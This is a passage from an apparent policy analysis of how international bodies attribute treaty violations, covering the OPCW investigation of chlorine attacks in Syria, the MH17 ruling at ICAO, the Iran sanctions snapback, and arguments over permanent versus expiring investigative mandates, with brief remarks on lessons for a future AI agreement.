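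The other was to move a cylinder from an earlier chlorine attack. The valve's colour indicated roughly how long ago the cylinder had released its gas. A similar valve from Saraqib was red-brown less than 12 hours after that attack, but a layer of corrosion had covered it by the time the FFM photographed it 14 days later. By this comparison, the Kafr Zeita cylinder had probably released its gas within the previous few days, though a single comparison cannot give a precise date. The IIT knew of no other attack nearby from which the cylinder could have come.

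The investigators also argued from the munition's design. The cylinder sat in a metal cradle with three fins, a design that first appeared in this attack and later became standard in the government's chlorine attacks. A forger would presumably have copied a munition the government was already known to use, not one it adopted only later. This argument depends on the later attacks being genuine, and the IIT itself had attributed several of those to the government.

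### Kafr Zeita: who dropped the cylinder

To work out how the cylinder had arrived, the ballistics expert simulated its impact on rocky soil. The damage matched an impact at 120 metres per second and at an angle within 20 degrees of perpendicular to the slope. The valley's sides were only 20 to 30 metres high, so a cylinder pushed off the edge could not have reached that speed. The munition was also too big to have been fired from any known artillery piece or improvised launcher in the war.

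A second expert ran more than 40,000 simulations of drops from the air. Three situations fitted:

- a slow helicopter above 800 metres
- a helicopter near its top speed above 550 metres
- an aeroplane flying very slowly at no more than 150 metres

The IIT rejected the aeroplane explanation because the manoeuvre made little tactical sense and the flight path it required contradicted witness accounts. Twenty witnesses to the attack said they saw or heard a helicopter. The size of the cylinder narrowed the type of helicopter to the Mi-8/17.

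The opposition had no crewed aircraft. That left the Syrian and Russian air forces, which both flew Mi-8/17s and together controlled the airspace. The investigators used satellite images and front-line positions to narrow 13 airfields within range to four. Witnesses, including at least five spotters who tracked aircraft to warn people on the ground, pointed to Hama airbase. Documents and at least one other witness indicated that the air force had put several helicopters there under the Tiger Forces. The IIT found no information that Russia had taken part.

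The evidence for the helicopter flight is the weakest part of the case. In September 2025 Syria's new government gave the IIT flight records for Hama airbase, which showed no Mi-8/17 taking off at the right time. Experts told the investigators that leaving a chemical mission out of the official records would have been consistent with the old government's secrecy. That may well be true, but it means the records could hardly have cleared the government. The IIT also had recordings said to be of the pilot talking to flight control, but could not authenticate them.

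The evidence that an aircraft dropped a chlorine cylinder is very strong. The evidence about who flew it is more circumstantial, though enough to meet the "reasonable grounds" standard. The IIT could not establish who had given the order, but it obtained information that the General Command, under Assad's authority, had delegated the use of chlorine to commanders in the field.

The investigators also did not visit the valley. Security and logistical problems kept them away even after the new government gave them access, and experts thought that little evidence would remain after so many years. Russia had strongly criticized the failure to visit the site at Khan Shaykhun. The omission matters less here because the IIT had the munition.

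The investigation took 21 months. Under a one-year mandate like the JIM's, it would have needed at least one renewal vote before it finished. The IIT would also have needed several earlier renewals to still exist when Assad fell and Syria opened its archives.

### Suspending and restoring Syria's rights

The Ltamenah report was the first test of whether governments would act on the IIT's findings. When the Executive Council met in July 2020, Western governments pressed it to condemn Syria, and France called the conclusions "clear-cut", according to Space War's *Western powers seek condemnation of Syria over sarin attacks* (2020). The Council gave Syria 90 days to meet its demands.

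The deadline had a legal purpose. Abdulghany explains that the convention allows the Conference to suspend a member's rights if the member has failed to comply with a request to correct the situation. The Council therefore had to make the request before the Conference could impose the penalty. When the Conference imposed it in April 2021, only 15 members voted against, compared with 24 against the attribution mandate in 2018, even though the members were now punishing a state.

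The penalty was mild. Syria remained a member with all its obligations and could still attend meetings and submit documents. There is little sign that the suspension changed Assad's behaviour, since Syria began to cooperate with the IIT only after he fled in December 2024.

In February 2025 the new authorities received the Director-General, Fernando Arias, in Damascus, along with the first IIT member to enter Syria. They opened sites and archives, and in June 2026 they amended Syria's declaration to include facilities and munitions that Assad's government had concealed. Newsday reported that inspectors had already found dozens of undeclared chemical bombs and rockets. These discoveries supported the IIT members' inference from Ltamenah, drawn in 2020 and 2021, that Syria had kept part of its arsenal.

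Syria still had not met all the demands of July 2020. In November 2025 the OPCW let the Council restore Syria's rights anyway, but stated that this set no precedent. According to *OPCW Executive Council Adopts Draft Decision by Qatar to Reinstate Syria's Rights* (Qatar's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), Qatar drafted the Council's decision to restore them and 66 other members co-sponsored it.

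The Council adopted it by consensus on 9 July 2026. The OPCW said the reason was a "significant change in circumstances" since Assad's fall (Taha, 2026, *Syria regains voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog*). On the same day the Council approved plans and agreements for destroying the remaining weapons and inspecting two storage sites. The obligations to declare and destroy everything and the mandate to identify perpetrators stayed in force.

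### The Office of Special Missions

Since 1 June 2025 the Director-General has run the OPCW's work in Syria through an Office of Special Missions, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Implementation of Decision C-SS-4/DEC.3* (2026). The office coordinates checks on Syria's declaration, the destruction of weapons, the FFM's inquiries into whether attacks happened, and the IIT's inquiries into who carried them out. In October 2025 the Secretariat re-established a continuous presence in Damascus.

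In their 2018 decision, the OPCW's members told the Secretariat to make "arrangements" but did not name a team. This presumably let Arias reorganise the work without another vote. That freedom is useful, but a Director-General who disliked attribution could also use it to give the work fewer people or a lower priority. A mandate with no end date therefore does not guarantee the size or independence of the team that carries it out.

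Three cases from the IIT's original list of nine remain, all from April 2014: two attacks on Al-Tamanah and an earlier one on Kafr Zeita. In December 2025 the Secretariat asked Syria for information about them. More cases may follow. As of March 2026 the FFM was preparing a report on another 16 incidents, and any it confirms will fall within the attribution mandate without a new vote.

Syria continued to cooperate through the autumn. In September 2026 the OPCW confirmed that Syria had destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs, the first such work since 2014 (Al-Monitor, *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge*, 2026). In October Syria's state news agency reported that the government had given the OPCW about 100,000 documents on the old chemical weapons programme (Jeles, *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime’s chemical program*, 2026). The new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior,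 praised Syria's cooperation in November (Ibrahim, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*, 2026). If the documents include orders or delivery records, they could help the investigators establish who ordered each attack, which they have so far been unable to do.

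## The case for writing attribution into the treaty

When the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention voted to create the IIT in 2018, the treaty had been in force for 21 years and every delegation knew which government the team would investigate. Supporters of writing attribution into a treaty see that as the worst time to decide. They want states to agree to it during drafting, before there is a suspect.

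### Consent before there is a suspect

A government negotiating a treaty can't be sure whether it will one day accuse another member, be accused itself or have to defend an ally, so it has some reason to want an inquiry that would be fair in all three positions. After an attack, it knows which position it is in. Russia, for example, voted for the JIM twice before the Khan Shaykhun attack and vetoed its renewal afterwards.

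If the members consent to attribution in the treaty, nobody needs to vote for an investigation to begin or continue. An accused government can still deny the facts and keep investigators out, but it has no vote to block and cannot dispute the legal basis the way opponents of the IIT have. Removing the power to attribute violations would take an amendment, and amendments are slow even when members want them. After a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the members of the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, adopted an amendment against such attacks within a year, but it did not enter into force until 1998.

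Treaty text can also save time if the members pay for a team in advance. The IIT began work more than two years after the attacks on Ltamenah. And the same text binds every member, including the friends of the states that wrote it. When states create each investigation separately, a government with enough friends may never be investigated.

The claim that a guaranteed inquiry deters attacks better than one an ally might prevent is shakier. The JIM had already blamed Assad's government for three chlorine attacks when the Syrian air force dropped sarin on Khan Shaykhun. Perhaps Assad was counting on Russia to end the JIM and would have worried more about an inquiry that Russia could not end, but there is no good way to test this.

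The first step of the argument also has a weakness, because governments know more about their own futures than it assumes. A government with a secret weapons programme knows it may face an accusation, and a great power with many client states knows it will often be defending one of them. Such governments can hold out for exceptions, or for an attribution power too weak to threaten them.

### Proposals for a permanent UN investigator

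Human rights lawyers have written the most detailed plan for an investigative body set up before any crime occurs. *Is It Time to Create a Standing Independent Investigative Mechanism (SIIM)?* (Abbott and Zia-Zarifi, 2019) made an early case for one. The International Commission of Jurists, a private organisation of 60 judges and lawyers, set out the full design in *Options for the establishment of a Standing Independent Investigative Mechanism (SIIM)* (2022). It consulted 24 experts, including the heads of the UN's investigative mechanisms for Syria and Myanmar.

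The paper criticizes the UN for repeatedly starting investigations from nothing. It lists eleven that UN bodies created between 2016 and 2022, most of which had to find their own staff, money and computer systems. The fact-finding mission on Libya could not begin investigating for nine months because the UN was short of cash and had frozen recruitment. The 2022 commission on Ukraine had one of the broadest mandates, but the UN was considering about 20 staff for it, including support staff. Pablo de Greiff, one of its members, called the idea of seriously fulfilling that mandate "completely unrealistic".

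Politics also affects what each investigation may do. A senior diplomat told the commission that the drafters of one mandate had aimed for a "lite" version of the Syria and Myanmar mechanisms, because a full one might not have passed the Human Rights Council. Victims in one country can therefore get a much weaker inquiry than victims in another. Inkstick's *The US should back the creation of a Standing Independent Investigative Mechanism* points out that winning each vote also takes diplomatic effort from supporters.

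The proposed mechanism would keep a core group of investigators, analysts and lawyers, with systems for storing digital evidence and protecting witnesses, and would hire country specialists as needed. The jurists want to separate the decision to create the mechanism from the decision to start a case, which would ideally be made by a panel of independent experts from different regions. UN political bodies could also refer cases, but a case would no longer need the support of a majority of governments to start.

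Not all supporters go that far. In The Geneva Observer's *Building permanent support for UN mandated investigations*, the former US war crimes ambassador Stephen Rapp describes a standing division that would receive its mandates from a UN body or support other investigations. That would solve the staffing problem, but governments would still vote on each case.

Nobody in this group is asking for a treaty. The jurists want the Human Rights Council or the General Assembly to create the mechanism by resolution, partly to avoid the Security Council veto. A later majority could presumably abolish it the same way. The jurists also concede that the mechanism could not force a state to cooperate, and they want the UN to keep creating some separate investigations to bring in new people and prevent the standing body from stagnating. Their arguments for permanent staff are good, but they only partly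 support treaty text, because a permanent team created by resolution could start just as quickly.

### Inspectors who need no new mandate

The founding treaty of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has given it a reporting power since 1957. Under Article XII of the treaty, known as the Statute, inspectors must report any non-compliance to the Director General, who must pass the report to the Board of Governors, a body of 35 states. This does not require a government's request, and no government can veto it. If the Board finds a breach, it must call on the state to correct it and must inform all IAEA members, the Security Council and the General Assembly.

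The "if" leaves room for politics. In November 2003 the Director General reported that Iran had repeatedly failed to meet its obligations over a long period. Britain, France and Germany were negotiating with Iran, and the Board did not formally find Iran in noncompliance until September 2005, when it voted 22 to 1 with 12 abstentions. It reported the case to the Security Council the following February. The Statute guaranteed that governments would receive the facts, but they took almost two years to act on them.

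IAEA inspectors also have an easier question to answer than the IIT. They mostly check material that a government has promised to account for, so if some goes missing, it is usually obvious which state has to explain. Inspectors would have the same advantage under an AI agreement in which members declared their large computing sites, but tracing a cyberattack by an AI system back to its operator would be closer to the IIT's work. Even when a state has a duty to report, its government can shut inspectors out, as Iran has.

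### The ruling on flight MH17

On 17 July 2014 a surface-to-air missile shot down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine, killing all 298 people on board. A year later Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution to set up an international tribunal. The Netherlands and Australia could not simply sue Russia at the International Court of Justice, because Russia does not recognise its jurisdiction, according to Value the Markets' *Russia is responsible for downing MH17 over Ukraine in 2014*.

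However, Russia belonged to the Chicago Convention, which the Soviet Union had joined in 1970. Under Article 84, a member that cannot settle a dispute about the convention by negotiation can take it to the Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a body of 36 states. The accused state does not have to consent to the particular case, and no party to the dispute may vote on it.

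Australia and the Netherlands filed their case in March 2022. Russia withdrew from the proceedings in 2024, as RBC-Ukraine reported, but the Council continued them. On 12 May 2025 it upheld the claims as "well founded in fact and in law", according to ICAO. The UK Government's *MH17* says a clear majority voted in favour. The Council held that Russia had breached Article 3 bis, the amendment that followed the Korean airliner attack, and issued its full decision on 30 June. This was the first dispute between members that the Council had decided on the merits.

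This is the best evidence for getting states to consent in advance. Russia could veto a tribunal that other states proposed after the missile hit, but not a procedure the Soviet Union had accepted 44 years earlier.

The case is less helpful on other points. The Council did no investigating of its own. It considered written submissions and held hearings, while prosecutors from the Netherlands, Australia, Belgium, Malaysia and Ukraine had run a joint criminal investigation for years. Russia says it proposed that the Council conduct a full international inquiry and that the Council refused for political reasons. That complaint is not very convincing from the government that vetoed the tribunal and walked out of the hearings, but it is true that Article 84 lets the Council judge a dispute without giving it investigators. The process was also slow, with the ruling coming almost eleven years after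 the attack, and more than seven of those years passed before the two governments filed.

Russia appealed to the International Court of Justice on 18 September 2025. AP (2025) reports that Russia disputes the Council's jurisdiction, choice of law, factual findings and procedure. *Can an aggressor invoke Article 89 of the Chicago Convention* (Pezzano, 2026) explains Russia's argument from Article 89, which provides that "in case of war" the convention does not affect the freedom of action of the states involved. Russia concludes that the convention does not apply to armed conflict and that the Council therefore had no power to hear the case. The Council had read the article more narrowly, as protecting only military operations that comply with the laws of war.

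Pezzano goes further, arguing that a state should not be able to escape a treaty by pointing to a war that it started illegally. This seems right in principle, but as he admits, it would be hard to apply here because no authoritative body has determined that Russia was the aggressor in eastern Ukraine in 2014. The result may depend on an exception that diplomats wrote in 1944 and that the members could not easily have removed, because entrenchment protects a treaty's awkward exceptions as well as its useful powers.

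Under Article 86, the appeal also suspends the Council's decision until the court has ruled. So the default rule, which favoured the accusers until the Council decided, now favours Russia. In September 2026 the five governments behind the criminal investigation noted the pending appeal in Government.nl's *Statement by the Joint Investigation Team Member States* (2026). On 5 November Russia's foreign ministry said that the Council's decision was frozen and that the case had moved to the merits, according to *Россия в суде ООН намерена вскрыть предвзятость расследователей по MH17* (2026), from the Russian state news agency ПРАЙМ. Later that month, The Hague Insider's *Dutch government’s MH17 costs rise to €220 million* (2026) reported that Russia was delaying the compensation proceedings.

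Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom also used this procedure against Iran, whose forces shot down a Ukrainian airliner in January 2020. Iran objected to the Council's jurisdiction and lost. Its application to the International Court of Justice (2025) shows that it appealed in April 2025, before the Council had reached the merits. An accused state can therefore use appeals to slow a case at more than one stage.

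It is unclear whether the rule would work as well against a Western power. After an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the ICAO Council deplored the incident but did not find that the United States had broken the convention. The comparison is imperfect because Iran had not brought a formal Article 84 case. The two governments settled in 1996.

### The commission that waits for consent

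Permanence has not been enough to keep the International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission busy. States provided for it in Article 90 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions on the laws of war. *The International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission*, a factsheet from the International Committee of the Red Cross, describes it as a permanent body of 15 members whose main purpose is to investigate grave breaches and other serious violations. The Commission came into being in 1991, once 20 states had accepted its competence.

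The commission has power over a state that has joined the protocol only if the state also makes a separate declaration or agrees to an inquiry into a particular conflict. As the ICRC explains, acceptance is reciprocal, so a state that makes the declaration can request inquiries only about others that have made it. The problem with requiring this acceptance is that a government that expects to face accusations can join the protocol without making the declaration.

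*La Commission internationale humanitaire d'établissement des faits* (2010) describes the commission as the only new measure the drafters added to strengthen implementation of the law, and says that no state had ever asked it to investigate. The best-known attempt to use it came after an American aircraft attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in October 2015, killing 42 people. The charity called for an inquiry and the commission offered its services, but neither the United States nor Afghanistan agreed. The commission's first investigation came in 2017, after an explosion killed a member of an international monitoring patrol in eastern Ukraine. The request came from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, which ran the patrol, rather than from a state at war.

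Russia and Ukraine had both accepted the commission's competence by 1990, and Russia didn't withdraw its acceptance until 2019. Lack of consent therefore doesn't explain why neither requested an inquiry into the other's conduct when fighting began in 2014. One reason may be that the commission works in confidence. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law's *International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission* describes the commission's process as a way to defuse accusations between warring parties. A government that wants to publicize what its enemy did has little use for a report it may not be able to publish.

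A body can therefore be permanent without having a permanent power to start work. The Article 90 commission, for example, is permanent but has no reliable way to start. The ICAO Council has a reliable way to start but no investigators for the job. The IAEA has both a reliable way to start and the investigators.

| Body | Investigators ready in advance | Who can start a case | What the accused state can do |
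|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Yes | The inspectors | Refuse access; lobby the Board |
| ICAO Council, Article 84 | No | Any member in the dispute | Appeal, which suspends the decision |
| Article 90 commission | 15 members, but no standing field team | A state that has accepted its competence | Never accept, or withdraw acceptance |
| Proposed UN mechanism | Yes | Independent experts or a UN body | Refuse to cooperate |

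The third column probably matters most to a treaty drafter. Governments are reluctant to start formal cases against each other, even when a treaty allows it. In the first 25 years of the Chemical Weapons Convention, no member requested a challenge inspection. The Netherlands and Australia lost hundreds of citizens and residents on MH17, yet took more than seven years to go to the ICAO Council. IAEA inspectors don't have that choice, because reporting a breach is part of their job. A drafter who wants routine attribution would need to give the staff a similar duty, and write into the treaty that they can act without the accused state's consent or another state's complaint.

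## The case for mandates that expire

People who want investigations to have end dates make two arguments. One, made by Russia, is that blaming a state for an attack is a question of peace and security, and so belongs to the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto. The other, which would apply to any organisation, is that states should be able to correct, stop or limit a body they have created, and may agree to more if they know that they can. A government can find the second argument persuasive even if it rejects Russia's view of the Security Council.

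### Russia's claim for the Security Council

Georgy Kalamanov led Russia's delegation in The Hague. On 27 June 2018, after the OPCW's members had voted to create the IIT, Kalamanov (2018), in *Statement by Mr G.V. Kalamanov*, said that only the Security Council may take coercive measures against states and that attribution is "one of the most important elements of that competency". Two weeks later Kalamanov (2018), in *Statement by G.V. Kalamanov*, told the OPCW's Executive Council that a mandate to identify perpetrators "would mean the imposition of sanctions against a specific State", which he said only the Security Council could do.

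The argument starts from the UN Charter, which gives the Security Council primary responsibility for peace and security and lets it order sanctions or authorise force. Governments usually want an official finding of guilt before taking such steps. If another organisation can make that finding, it can start a process that the Council is meant to control, and the permanent members lose the chance to veto it.

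China also voted against the IIT, but in its statements to the OPCW it makes a narrower objection about what the organisation's treaty allows, which Russia also raises. China (2020) called the 2018 decision "beyond the framework of the CWC", and China (2026) asked members to bring investigations back within the convention.

Even if Russia is right about the Security Council, that doesn't mean a mandate must expire, because the Council could create an investigation with no end date. An end date gives each permanent member another chance to veto the investigation after seeing its findings.

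The best reply is that "primary" does not mean "exclusive", as the International Court of Justice said in a 1962 opinion on UN expenses. The court reserved to the Council only the power to order coercive action, and an IIT report contains no orders. OPCW members later suspended Syria's voting rights, but Syria had those rights only as a member. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, members must also bring especially grave cases to the Security Council and the General Assembly, along with "relevant information and conclusions". Its drafters evidently expected the OPCW to reach conclusions before the Council acted.

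The Security Council's control over attribution did not stop states from taking coercive action without its approval. The United States bombed Shayrat airbase in April 2017, more than six months before the JIM reported on Khan Shaykhun.

Kalamanov had a better point about accountability. He complained that the Director-General could now assign blame alone, with no controls by the members or the Executive Council. He exaggerated, since the Director-General must report to both and the members can change the mandate. But changing it takes a two-thirds majority, and a government could reasonably want an easier way to restrain the investigators.

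### Renewal as a check on investigators

A renewal date forces members to review an investigation's work and gives critics leverage. Russia fairly complained in 2017 that the JIM took no samples at Shayrat, and the renewal was an obvious chance to require sampling in future. Members can also let an investigation expire once it has finished its job. Without a renewal date, someone has to propose closing it, and few governments will make the diplomatic effort to shut a small office that no longer does much.

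Mandates can also grow. By 2026, the IIT's one-paragraph mandate on Syria had led to an Office of Special Missions and a continuous presence in Damascus. China objected that year to the "institutionalization" of attribution. Each step may have been sensible, but apart from budget votes, the members never had to decide whether they wanted everything the mandate had grown into.

However, renewal is a crude way to improve an investigation. A member that wants better sampling has to threaten the entire inquiry to get it. A member that wants no inquiry can make the same demand until the mandate runs out, and the other members cannot easily tell which motive is behind it. Even a successful renewal interrupts the work, as the JIM found in 2016.

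### Koremenos's model of treaty duration

Time limits may help states reach an agreement in the first place. The political scientist Barbara Koremenos modelled this in a 2001 article, *Loosening the Ties that Bind*. In the simplest version of her model, two states expect to gain from an agreement but do not know how the gains will be divided in practice. They can sign a long agreement, or a short one that they renegotiate after seeing how it works, though renegotiating uses up some of the gains.

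To illustrate the trade-off, suppose an agreement produces 10 units of benefit a year for two years. The yearly split is equally likely to be 8 to 2 or 2 to 8, and it will stay the same unless the states renegotiate.

- If they sign for two years, each state ends up with 16 or 4. The average is 10.
- If they sign for one year and then renegotiate an even split, at a cost of *c* each, each state ends up with 13 − *c* or 7 − *c*. The average is 10 − *c*.

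A government that cares only about the average outcome will sign for two years, but one that dislikes risk may prefer the short agreement because the worst outcome under it is better. For example, a government whose satisfaction grows with the square root of its gains will prefer the short agreement whenever *c* is below 0.75.

The model therefore predicts more time limits when states are more uncertain about how the gains will be divided or more averse to risk. It predicts fewer when renegotiation is difficult or when there is a lot of "noise", meaning outside events that affect the results. If a bad year might be bad luck, the states learn little from it about the agreement itself, so they have less reason to wait and renegotiate.

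States can sign a temporary agreement and later replace it with a permanent one. Koremenos's main example is the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted it to last indefinitely, but states such as West Germany and Italy did not want to renounce nuclear weapons for good before they knew how the treaty would work. The negotiators settled on 25 years, and in 1995 the members made the treaty permanent.

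Koremenos (2005), in *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, tested the predictions about uncertainty, risk and cost on a random sample of agreements and found support for them. In Koremenos's book *The Continent of International Law*, the typical agreement in the sample has a finite duration, as do just over half of the environmental agreements and more than 80 percent of the economic ones. Koremenos (2019) argues that in common conditions a time limit makes a commitment credible, though one might expect states to show commitment by binding themselves for as long as possible. If circumstances might turn against a government, it is more likely to keep a promise for ten years than forever.

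The JIM fits this reasoning. Russia accepted it with a one-year limit and would probably have vetoed a permanent one, given that it vetoed the JIM's renewal in 2017. The conditions in the model also seem likely to hold for an AI agreement, because governments cannot foresee how much verification will burden each of them as the technology changes.

But the model fits attribution less well than it fits trade. In the model, states learn how the gains are divided and then adjust the shares. A government that learns that investigators are about to blame its ally wants to stop the investigation, not adjust its share, and there may be no terms that both it and the victims would accept. Koremenos's data also cover whole agreements, so they cannot show how well investigations with end dates perform. The model is a good argument for a time limit on technical rules, such as which sites inspectors may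 visit, but a weaker one for a time limit on the inquiry itself.

Renewal dates also help states that gain power before the renewal. Meyer argues in *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* (2010) that a state that expects to become more powerful gives up the chance to demand better terms later when it accepts an agreement that is hard to leave. A state that expects to fall behind should want as much as possible settled at the start.

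### The reverse veto and Iraq

The best-known warning against the reverse veto came from the legal scholar David Caron in a 1993 article. Galbraith (2015) notes in *Ending Security Council Resolutions* that Caron concluded resolutions do not expire naturally. To end an open-ended measure, the Council therefore has to pass a new resolution, which any permanent member can veto. One permanent member can thus keep in force a measure that needed broad support to begin, even if the other fourteen members want it to stop.

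The UN Security Council imposed a trade embargo on Iraq in August 1990, after Iraq invaded Kuwait. In April 1991 it passed resolution 687, which set ceasefire terms requiring Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. The Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to inspect and oversee most of the disarmament, while the IAEA dealt with the nuclear programme. Neither the embargo nor the inspections had an end date. The ban on Iraqi exports would end once the Council agreed that Iraq had disarmed, so the United States or Britain could keep it in place by withholding agreement.

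By the mid-1990s France and Russia wanted to ease the sanctions. In March 1997 the US Secretary of State, Madeleine Albright, said the United States disagreed with countries that argued that they should be lifted if Iraq met its weapons obligations. This weakened the inspectors' position, because Iraq had less reason to cooperate if the embargo would continue anyway.

UNSCOM's inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, just before the United States and Britain bombed it, and never returned. By then the commission had lost much of its credibility because American intelligence had used its inspections to spy on the Iraqi government. The Council replaced it with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), whose inspectors were UN employees rather than staff on loan from governments. So members could reform an open-ended body without letting its mandate expire first, though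 it took them a year and China, France and Russia abstained.

UNMOVIC is the better example of an investigation that outlived its task. Its inspectors worked in Iraq from November 2002 until March 2003, when they left ahead of the American-led invasion. The Council lifted most of the trade sanctions that May but kept UNMOVIC. Its staff stayed in New York for another four years, studying satellite images and writing quarterly reports about a country they could not enter. One obstacle to closing it was that Russia wanted the inspectors to formally confirm that Iraq had disarmed. The Council closed UNMOVIC in June 2007 by 14 votes to none, with Russia abstaining.

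The experience changed how the Council wrote sanctions. Galbraith cites a 2002 article by the lawyer Lutz Oette on the end of the Council's unlimited sanctions, and gives the example of the March 2001 sanctions on Liberia, which were limited to one year. Galbraith adds that members may be wary of letting a resolution pass if they know how hard it will be to undo.

Caron's objection is strong for an embargo but weaker for an investigation. The embargo impoverished a population, so one government's power to prolong it was a serious matter. UNMOVIC's extra four years cost some money. An attribution body that continues for too long may also make unfair accusations, but governments can answer those.

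No single government can block a decision to end an open-ended body at the OPCW. In the Security Council, an end date only shifts the deciding veto from a permanent member that wants to keep the body to one that wants to end it. Caron proposed keeping the measures open-ended but writing an easier voting rule for ending them into the original resolution.

### How the Iran snapback worked

Diplomats deliberately used the reverse veto in 2015. Under that year's nuclear deal, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The United States had good reason not to lift the existing UN sanctions. They had no general end date, so it could keep them by vetoing their removal. If it agreed to lift them and Iran then cheated, Russia or China could veto new ones.

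Resolution 2231, which the Council adopted unanimously in July 2015, dealt with this by having members vote on whether to continue sanctions relief instead of whether to restore sanctions. Under the procedure Galbraith describes, any state in the deal could notify the Council that another was seriously failing to keep it. The old sanctions then returned automatically unless the Council adopted a resolution continuing the relief within 30 days. A permanent member that wanted the sanctions back only had to veto that resolution, and Russia and China could not block their return by voting no.

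The deal required states to go through a dispute procedure first, so the whole process would take at least 65 days. The resolution would also expire after ten years, in October 2025, and the old sanctions would then be gone for good. The negotiators had combined a default that favoured the accusers with a time limit that favoured Iran.

All fifteen members spoke in favour of the resolution, and none questioned whether the mechanism was lawful. The mechanism probably made the deal possible, since President Obama could tell Americans that the United States could restore the sanctions without anyone else's support.

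The United States tried to use the mechanism in 2020, two years after President Trump had left the deal. Almost all the other members answered that the United States had no right to use it because it was no longer a participant, and in practice the sanctions did not return. Even a mechanism that needs no vote depends on members agreeing that someone has validly triggered it.

### September 2025 and after

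France, Germany and Britain triggered the mechanism on 28 August 2025, seven weeks before it would have expired. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief* records that the Council failed to adopt a resolution continuing the sanctions relief on 19 September. A week later Russia and China proposed extending the deal's ten-year term by six months. The proposal failed, with 4 votes in favour, 9 against and 2 abstentions, according to the United Nations summary of that meeting. The sanctions returned on 27 September.

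Russia, China and Iran said that this had no legal effect. According to Security Council Report (2025), a research organisation that follows the Council, they argued that the three European governments had sided with the United States after it left the deal, had kept some of their own sanctions on Iran and had not exhausted the dispute procedure. They also argue that the whole resolution expired on its ten-year date in October 2025, and that the Council's work on Iran's nuclear programme ended with it (Security Council Report, 2026). The Europeans and their allies reply that the sanctions had already returned by then, so only the paragraphs suspending them expired.

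The UN Secretariat treated the sanctions as back in force and restored the list of people and companies they covered. The return of the sanctions also revived the 1737 Committee, which oversees them, and a panel of experts to investigate violations. Russia and China could not prevent this by voting, but they could refuse to help staff the two bodies.

The committee needed a chair, and all fifteen Council members have to agree on who chairs such committees. The dispute also held up appointments to the Council's other committees. The National's *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight month deadlock* (2026) reported in August that members still had not settled that year's appointments. Secretary-General António Guterres proposed experts for the panel, but their appointment also required consensus, so the Council went the whole year without a panel, according to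 Nichols's *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran* (2026).

In March 2026 the United States, which held the Council's rotating presidency, tried to act as the committee's chair and drafted the report that the committee must submit to the Council every 90 days. But the committee adopts its reports by consensus (Security Council Report, *June 2026 Monthly Forecast*, 2026), and Russia and China objected. In June the Council voted 11 to 2, with 2 abstentions, to hold a meeting on the subject, which it could do because no member can veto a procedural decision. At that meeting Liberia proposed that the Secretariat provide interim reports, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*.

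Unlike the committee, the panel had an end date, 26 September 2026. On 17 September the United States proposed renewing it for a year. Eleven members voted in favour, Pakistan and Somalia abstained, and Russia and China vetoed it. Nebenzia, Russia's ambassador, said the draft had no legal basis because the return of the sanctions had been illegal, according to the Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026).

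| What returned in September 2025 | End date | What Russia and China did | Position after 26 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | None | Refused to recognise them | In force, according to the Secretariat and most Council members |
| 1737 Committee | None | Withheld agreement on a chair and reports | In existence but barely functioning |
| Panel of experts | 26 September 2026 | Withheld agreement on members, then vetoed renewal | Ended |

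The lack of a panel mattered because the United States was accusing Russia itself of breaking the sanctions. An editorial from VOA, the US government's broadcaster, reported the allegation that Russia had supplied Iran with attack helicopters in January 2026. Without a panel, the Council had no investigators of its own to check this. France said after the vetoes that it would study other ways to enforce the sanctions. One possibility is a monitoring team of Western governments outside the UN, like the one formed after the North Korea panel ended in 2024. Russia and China would presumably reject its findings too.

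The reversed default worked as intended for the sanctions, which returned against the wishes of two permanent members, but it did much less for the investigators. Even when an investigation has an open-ended mandate, a single member can still block it if appointing its staff requires consensus.

### Review without automatic expiry

Members who want regular scrutiny can require a review and still let the investigation continue if they cannot agree. The UN considered both review and expiry in UN80, the reform programme Guterres launched in 2025. The programme's review found that more than 85 percent of mandates had no provision for review or termination (Global Issues, *A mandate for change*, 2025). Guterres proposed including expiry clauses in new resolutions (IISD, *UN80 Initiative launches report reviewing implementation of mandates*).

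A working group open to all UN members then spent several months on the proposals. *UN 80 resolution on Mandate Creation, Implementation and Review* (Dodds, 2026) gives the text of a resolution that would commit members to clauses and timelines for reviewing new mandates, but to "retirement clauses" only "as appropriate". This suggests that governments found regular reviews easier to accept than automatic endings. But the UN was mostly trying to reduce waste across thousands of mandates, so the text is only loose guidance for an investigation that some members want to end.

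Reviews can also change little. Guterres complained that members discuss the same mandates every year, often with only marginal changes. In a worse case, Resolution 687 required the Council to review the ban on selling goods to Iraq every 60 days. The embargo still lasted until 2003 because the majority could not use the reviews to overrule a permanent member that wanted to keep it.

A review matters only if the number of members needed to act on it can realistically be reached. The Non-Proliferation Treaty required a conference after 25 years, where a simple majority of members would decide whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. No state had a veto, and the treaty text did not list ending the treaty as an option.

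## The case for adding attribution by a vote of member states

The OPCW's members took a middle course in 2018. The CWC gives the organisation general powers over compliance, and when the members needed attribution, they voted to use those powers for it.

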